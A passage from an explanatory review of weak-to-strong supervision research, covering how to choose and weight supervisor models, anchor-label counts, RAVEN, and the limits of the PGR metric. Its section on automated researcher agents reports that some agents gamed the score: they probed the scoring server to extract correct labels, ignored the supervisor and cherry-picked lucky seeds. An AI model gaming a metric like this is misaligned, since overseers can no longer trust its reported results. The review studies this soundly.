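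The norm depends heavily on how one calculates it, though. If P_s and P_w are exact projections, it equals 1 whenever the student has more independent features than the supervisor, because the supervisor must then miss some direction completely. Xue and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to directions in which the features vary little. For Qwen-7B, they tried up to 98 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the one whose norm correlated best with the students' actual errors. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6. But finding the best combination requires correct labels, so a developer without any should expect a weaker correlation than the published ones.

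The norm also describes only a supervisor's features, not what the supervisor learned to do with them. In the Qwen-7B experiment, Xue and colleagues calculated it before fine-tuning the supervisors, so it would have been the same whether the labels used for fine-tuning were correct or biased. Nobody can calculate the norm for a human supervisor.

### Supervisors that make different mistakes

A supervisor can also help by being right where the student is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are:

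similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models give the same answer when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two equally accurate models would reach if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, always with full confidence. Their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. If they are never wrong on the same question, they agree on 60 percent, and their similarity is −0.25. Calculating chance agreement requires knowing the correct answers to some questions, because it depends on the models' accuracy.

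Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, since an untrained student can learn more from a supervisor that is much more accurate than it is. Controlling for the accuracy gap shrank the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12 percent of the remaining variation in improvement.

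This is weak support for choosing a supervisor by similarity. The 180 training runs differed in task as well as in supervisor, so the correlation doesn't show which supervisor is best for a given task. It also doesn't show that making a supervisor less similar would help the student.

The students also correctly answered 42 percent of the questions that their supervisors got right and the ceiling model got wrong. This suggests that they learned something from their supervisors that training on correct labels had not taught the ceiling model. Some of those answers may be luck, since a second model trained on correct labels would also answer some hard questions differently from the first.

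Supervisors that make different mistakes may become harder to find as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

It is also risky to use a language model's verdicts in place of correct labels, because the model may share mistakes with the supervisors it judges. The researchers had nine models judge answers from 39 others, and each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). A developer who used such a judge to compare supervisors would tend to choose one that shares the judge's mistakes.

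### The part of the error that reaches the student

These criteria can conflict, because the norm favours a supervisor that covers everything the student can learn, while the similarity measure favours one that differs from the student. Li and Cai derive the quantity that matters for this choice, at least for simple students.

Write t for the correct function and t + e for the supervisor's, so that e is the supervisor's mistake. For any function, let P keep the part that the student can represent and Q keep the rest. If training is a projection, the student's error follows in three steps:

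1. The student learns the part of the weak labels that it can represent, P(t + e) = Pt + Pe.
2. The truth is t = Pt + Qt, so the student differs from it by Pe − Qt.
3. Pe and Qt are orthogonal, because one lies within what the student can represent and the other lies entirely outside it. Their average squares therefore add up:

student's error = ‖Qt‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The first term is the error that would remain even with correct labels, and it is the same for every supervisor. The choice therefore depends only on the second term, the error the student inherits from the supervisor. The supervisor's own error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², so its accuracy also reflects mistakes that don't affect this student.

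The formula also applies to mixtures of supervisors whose weights add up to one. For A and B, the most accurate mixture weights A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. Its error is 0.20, lower than either supervisor's, but a student trained on it has an error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a student trained on B alone. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights by the accuracy of the mixture can multiply the student's error above the floor by any factor.

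Training the student with ridge regression or early stopping requires an extra term, because errors in the labels can offset the student's bias. For example, suppose the correct grade is x1 and training shrinks every weight by a factor of 0.8. A supervisor that grades 1.25 x1 then produces a perfect student, while an accurate supervisor produces one with an error of 0.04.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

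To find the inherited error, developers need to know something about the correct answers. Li and Cai show this with a case in which unlimited unlabelled data isn't enough. Let u, z and v be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v. The supervisors are:

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The correct function is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

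| | Correct function ½u + v | Correct function −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error → its student's error | 3.25 → 4.25 | 11.25 → 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2's error → its student's error | 11.25 → 8.25 | 3.25 → 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Student's error with the best weights | 2 | 2 |

If supervisor 1 has weight a and supervisor 2 has weight 1 − a, the student learns (4a − 2)u + z. The best a makes 4a − 2 equal to the correct weight on u, so it is 5/8 if that weight is ½ and 3/8 if it is −½.

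The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so developers can't tell from them which weights to use. Using the wrong world's weights raises the student's error from 2 to 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method without correct labels can guarantee a better result. Developers also can't tell which students will improve on their supervisors' labels and which will do worse.

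Choosing among supervisors without labels therefore requires an assumption about them. Xue and colleagues assume that each supervisor learned from correct labels by a known method. Neither supervisor here would fit that assumption, since their outputs vary far more than the correct function does.

### How many correct labels settle the choice?

Developers can get the missing information from *anchors*, which are examples with correct labels. For two students a and b with predictions s_a and s_b, the difference in error is

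E[s_a²] − E[s_b²] − 2·E[t(s_a − s_b)]

The first two terms require only unlabelled inputs. The last depends on the correct answers, but only through a single average.

In the two-worlds example, the students differ by 4u, so the only unknown is the average of t times u, which is ½ in one world and −½ in the other. If developers estimate this average from n anchors without label noise and use the estimate to choose the weights, the student's expected error is 1/n above the best possible. Equal weights give an error 0.25 above the best possible, so choosing weights this way is better on average with as few as five anchors. With 100 anchors, the excess falls to 0.01.

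With more supervisors, the expected excess is at most

v²d/n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input, and d is the number of independent differences between the students. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1, however many features the student has. If v² is 1, choosing weights for five supervisors with 400 anchors costs at most 4/400 = 0.01. Developers who know exactly how each supervisor's answers derive from the truth, as they might for degraded copies, may need fewer anchors.

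Whether a student improves on its own supervisor is a separate question. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many anchors. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, getting two unrelated checks of this kind both right 90 percent of the time took 175 anchors, and getting 256 all right that often took 749.

Developers with enough anchors could train on the anchors alone. Suppose the label noise has variance 1, the target effectively has 104 dimensions, and the best mixture of five supervisors has an error 0.2 above the floor. By Li and Cai's estimate, choosing among the supervisors stops being worthwhile at about (104 − 4)/0.2 = 500 anchors.

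Random anchors can also miss rare cases. If a kind of input makes up 1 percent of the data, 100 random anchors have a 37 percent chance of including none of it, and 300 have a 5 percent chance. Two supervisors could then differ greatly on those inputs but look the same on the anchors. Deliberately choosing some anchors from those inputs would help, but Li and Cai's guarantees cover only random anchors.

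Their results also assume squared error and a linear learner, and all their tests use synthetic data, so the formulas can't be relied on to give the right number of anchors for a fully fine-tuned language model.

### Learning the weights without anchors

Anchors may be unavailable when supervisors have to label unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues studied supervisors that were trained on one kind of data and then labelled another. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption, such as blur and noise. Supervisors that were about equally accurate on familiar data differed much more on unfamiliar data, so the choice between them mattered more.

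Their method, RAVEN, learns how much to trust each supervisor while it trains the student:

1. Find the inputs on which all the supervisors agree, and train the student on those, with equal weights on the supervisors.
2. Move on to all the inputs, with the weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as the label.
3. Alternate between adjusting the student to fit the labels and adjusting the weights so that the labels fit the student.

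The table shows percentage accuracy with three supervisors, which were AlexNet image classifiers for the first three rows and half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for the last. The data came from new camera locations, hospitals, time periods or reviewers.

| Data | Average supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, equal weights | Student, learned weights | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
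| Wildlife photos | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tumour tissue | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

On the three image tasks, average PGR was 2 percent with one supervisor, 10 percent with equal weights and 16 percent with learned weights. So RAVEN helped, but most of the gap remained. On the Amazon reviews, it closed nearly all of a much smaller gap.

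In another experiment, supervisors trained to judge helpfulness labeled responses for harmlessness. GPT-4o preferred the trained student's responses to the untrained student's 64.0 percent of the time with learned weights, 62.7 percent with equal weights and 67.0 percent with correct labels.

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without any information about accuracy. On the image tasks, its students averaged 52.0 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for students trained only on the best supervisor. Developers couldn't identify that supervisor without correct labels.

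This works because the loss is a weighted sum of each supervisor's disagreement with the student, so reducing it shifts weight towards the supervisors the student already agrees with. Jeon and colleagues explain why these tend to be the accurate ones by assuming that the supervisors' combined prediction resembles the best supervisor's. But if two of three supervisors share a mistake, the student is likely to learn it first, and the weights will then favour those two. In the two-worlds example, a student trained with equal weights is equally far from both supervisors, so its agreement with them gives no reason to prefer either.

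RAVEN sometimes favoured the wrong supervisor, and it did so when the supervisors' accuracies varied more, which made the choice matter more. On the wildlife photos, the standard deviation of those accuracies was 7.1 points when RAVEN found the best supervisor and 9.8 points when it didn't. On tumour tissue, the figures were 3.4 and 6.9 points.

### A procedure for choosing

For developers who can get at least some correct labels, the evidence supports the following steps:

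1. Collect anchors from the data on which the student will be used. Most should be random, but some should come from rare or important inputs where the supervisors might share a blind spot. For the 1-percent group above, even 300 random anchors would include only about three examples.
2. If there are too many supervisors to train a student on each, shorten the list by accuracy on the anchors. Keep a few less accurate supervisors that make different mistakes, because B would otherwise lose to A. If the models' internal activity is accessible, the norm from Xue and colleagues can help to decide which ones to keep.
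3. Train one student on each remaining supervisor's labels, with the same settings each time. Training only a last layer is cheaper and closer to Li and Cai's theory, but the ranking may change when developers fine-tune the whole model.
4. Compare the students' errors on the anchors, not their gains, since C had the largest gain and the worst student. Small differences need many anchors. If two students are about equally accurate and disagree on 10 percent of inputs, 400 random anchors measure the difference in accuracy with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.
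5. Try mixtures of supervisors, and use the anchors to set the weights. With linear learners, developers can test many mixtures by averaging the students' predictions, without further training. Fully fine-tuned students need a new training run for each mixture.
6. If there are too few anchors to set the weights, start with equal weights, which beat a single supervisor on all three of Jeon and colleagues' image tasks. Use learned weights only if their student also does better on the anchors that are available.
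7. Test the final student on anchors that played no part in the choice. Li and Cai point out that an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid for a mixture chosen with the same anchors, because the winner may owe part of its score to luck.

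## How much of the gap is recovered in practice?

Even with a well-chosen supervisor, the share of the gap recovered depends on how developers train the student on the supervisor's labels. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The AI agents that Wen and colleagues tested in April 2026 recovered nearly all of it on one dataset of chat responses. The agents' methods did less well elsewhere, and the share recovered can be a misleading measure.

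### Nine agents and one score

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is eight times as large. The task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Both models trained on preferences from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, and the test also included two benchmarks with different data.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

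- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the confident ones
- drawing out the student's own judgements without labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned their PGR. Their best method reached 0.97.

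Each agent had a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, they still reached almost three times the human baseline, but this was well short of 0.97.

The agents could submit without limit, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test questions, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The results on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97.

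### What the methods took from the weak labels

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR | Role of the weak labels | Role of the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Choose between two opposite readings of the model's internal activity, and guide a first round of training | Finds a consistent way to compare responses |
| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Noisy evidence about each pair | Gives its own prior opinion of each pair |
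| Overlap density | 0.75 | Training targets for half of the examples | Shows which labels fit those of similar examples |
| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | Training targets, starting with the more confident half | Only learns from the labels |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Train the model to produce new labels | Shows which labels it can learn from, by how far its loss falls |

A judgement shouldn't depend on which response comes first, so consistency search looks for a direction in the strong model's internal activity that gives the same verdict in both orders. That direction could mean either "better" or "worse", so the method picks the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels. Even a supervisor slightly better than chance is usually enough to choose correctly. But this choice would not help if the direction tracked length instead of quality.

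The student then trains on the weak labels, mostly those that agree with this direction. Finally, the method tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that raise a score calculated without labels:

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to "A is better" when A comes first, and q is the probability it gives to "B is better" when B comes first. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The score rewards confidence and consistency, so a student that consistently preferred the worse response would score just as well, and only the weak labels discourage that preference.

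The posterior method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives A an 80 percent chance of being better than B, which is odds of 4 to 1, but the weak label favours B. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time on such pairs, the odds become 4 × 0.4/0.6, which gives A a 73 percent chance of being better. If it is right 90 percent of the time, A's chance falls to 31 percent, and the new label favours B.

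In both methods, the supervisor mostly helps select and correct judgements that the strong model can already make. Weak labels play a similar role in the latent-concept theory of Somerstep and colleagues, and supervision fails in the same way there when the strong model's own judgement is poor.

### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to checking maths answers and computer code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in code, where it scored about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in maths but made the student worse than its supervisor in code. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

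The researchers also tried the posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, because the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had read those preferences from a single token, "A" or "B", and suspect that letting the model reason first might work better. They tested only this method, so the trial doesn't rule out the others. However, nobody has yet shown that a PGR of 0.97 between two small models leads to a gain in a production model.

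Methods found by agents can carry over to somewhat larger models on other problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. The methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents used.

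### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem:

- In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor.
- In code, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which language model had written each program and which models were usually right.
- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five test examples they were least sure of.
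- Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. In maths and code, harder test questions didn't expose the shortcuts either, because the same patterns held in those questions. A high PGR therefore doesn't show that the student learned anything from its supervisor.

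*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports similar behaviour in experiments by researchers at Arcadia Impact. One agent decided that its score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in the hope of a lucky result. In the most successful run, the score reached its maximum almost immediately, and the agents then made up harder tests and improved their methods on those.

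### An earlier replication with open models

In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of 25 language datasets. On the other four, every model was nearly perfect.

The group then tried to improve on this, with little success:

| Change to the method | Result |
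|---|---|
| Confidence loss from Burns and colleagues | Better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average effect could be chance (p = 0.135) |
| Two other changes to the loss | No convincing improvement |
| Letting the student relabel the data and training a fresh copy, twice | No consistent improvement |
| Replacing weak labels with those of a simple classifier on the student's internal activity | Usually worse |
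| Dropping the 10 percent of labels that disagreed most with such a classifier | Usually worse |

The weak result for the confidence loss was unsurprising, since Burns and colleagues had found that it helped mainly with much larger students. EleutherAI points out that repeated relabelling, which trains a student on its own labels, may lead it to learn whatever function is easiest for it, even one unrelated to the task.

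EleutherAI concluded that plain training might already draw out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks. The agents' results suggest that this doesn't hold for chat preferences. Several of their methods use techniques that had failed for EleutherAI, including classifiers on internal activity, relabelling and filtering. But the agents worked on a task where plain training recovered less of the gap, and they had hundreds of hours of feedback based on correct labels. A developer supervising a model beyond human ability wouldn't have that feedback.

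### Newer models and smaller gaps

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested plain weak-to-strong training on six preference datasets. They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to supervise an 8-billion one, and Qwen3-1.7B to supervise Qwen3-8B. In this table, the gap is the ceiling's accuracy minus the supervisor's, and the gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, both in percentage points:

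| Dataset | Llama gap | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen3 gap | Qwen3 gain | Qwen3 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | 1.71 | 32% | 3.49 | −3.06 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.17 | 3.13 | 99% | 0.26 | 0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | 1.74 | 73% | 0.46 | −0.41 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.52 | 3.09 | 123% | 0.92 | 1.48 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | 4.91 | 146% | 0.08 | 0.82 | about 1,000% |
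| RAIL | 1.85 | 1.03 | 56% | 2.67 | −0.51 | −19% |

The Llama students gained 2.6 points on average out of a possible 3.1, a much larger share than Burns and colleagues recovered in reward modelling. But these gaps are small, and developers had already fine-tuned both Llama models as assistants, so the student had probably learned a good deal about what people prefer. The Qwen3 students beat their supervisor on only three of the six datasets.

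Le and colleagues also tested each student on other datasets about the same broad quality, helpfulness or harmlessness. On average, students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the new dataset's correct labels. Most of this shortfall came from the change of dataset, because a strong model trained on the *original* dataset's correct labels also fell 5.2 points short. The weak labels accounted for the remaining 1.2 points.

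Penalising the student for moving its internal activity away from that of the original model reduced that remainder to 0.2 points. This fits the idea that much of the student's performance comes from features it already had. The penalty did not reduce the other 5.2 points, and one Qwen3 student still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

### What PGR can hide

In the Qwen3 results, PGR is unstable because the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. The six PGRs average about 190 percent, yet the students were on average 0.2 points less accurate than their supervisors. The PKU-SafeRLHF result dominates the average PGR because the gap between its supervisor and ceiling was only 0.08 points.

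Such small gaps can also be accidents. On Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 71.05 percent, the student 71.50 and the ceiling 71.31. The supervisor's score had a standard deviation of 0.65 points over three runs, more than twice the gap. If it had been 0.65 points higher, at 71.70, the student would have been worse than its supervisor, but PGR would still have been positive:

(71.50 − 71.70) / (71.31 − 71.70) = 0.51

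Reporting all three scores avoids this problem. When summarising several datasets, dividing the total gain by the total gap is safer than averaging the ratios.

PGR also can't be calculated without correct labels. Developers can't tell Li and Cai's two worlds apart without such labels, yet the first supervisor's student has a PGR of −0.44 in one and 0.29 in the other, measured by squared error.

The "correct" labels may themselves be human judgements, as in HelpSteer3. A student that recovers the whole gap there has matched a model trained directly on people's preferences. That doesn't show that the student would judge well where people's preferences are mistaken, the case that motivated the research.

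Finally, rare failures barely change PGR, even when they are serious. Suppose one request in 10,000 gives the student an opportunity to do great damage, and the student always takes it. A random test of 2,300 requests, about the size of the Anthropic Helpful test set, has a 79 percent chance of containing no such request. In a test large enough to include these requests in proportion, the failures would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and PGR by 0.001 if the gap were 10 points. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 random cases without a failure, and someone who could recognise a failure in any of them.

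### Do small models make the same mistakes as people?

All these experiments use a small model in place of a person. One argument for this is that both can mislabel responses they don't understand, and both do worse on unfamiliar material. Jeon and colleagues compare a model that labels a new kind of data to a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. Small language models also learn from human writing, so they may pick up some human misconceptions. And the substitute needn't match people exactly if the results hold for many different supervisors. For example, EleutherAI's supervisor and student came from different model families, and the student still improved on every dataset where improvement was possible.

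On the other hand, small models' mistakes resemble those of large models in ways that people's may not. *CritICL* (2026) sorted language models' failures into types and compared how common each type was. The rank correlation of these frequencies between a group of small models and a large model of the same family was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes on individual questions also overlap more than chance would predict, which similar failure types alone would not show.

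The experiments could be too pessimistic, because a student may be more likely to correct human mistakes that it wouldn't make itself. Burns and colleagues warned that the experiments could also be too optimistic if future students can predict human mistakes well.

The supervisors also get help that people wouldn't have. Researchers normally fine-tune them on correct labels for the same task, so their mistakes are those of a model that has seen many right answers. People couldn't get this training for tasks beyond human ability, but they can look things up, discuss a difficult case or decline to label it. The small models in these experiments label everything they are given. Jeon and colleagues also doubt that copies of one network trained from different random starting points can represent the variety among human experts.

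Researchers could test the analogy between small models and human supervisors by asking non-experts to label questions that experts can answer. They would then train one student on those labels and another on labels from an equally accurate small model. If the student trained on the non-experts' labels copied more of its supervisor's mistakes, the PGRs from small models would overstate how much of the gap human supervision can recover.
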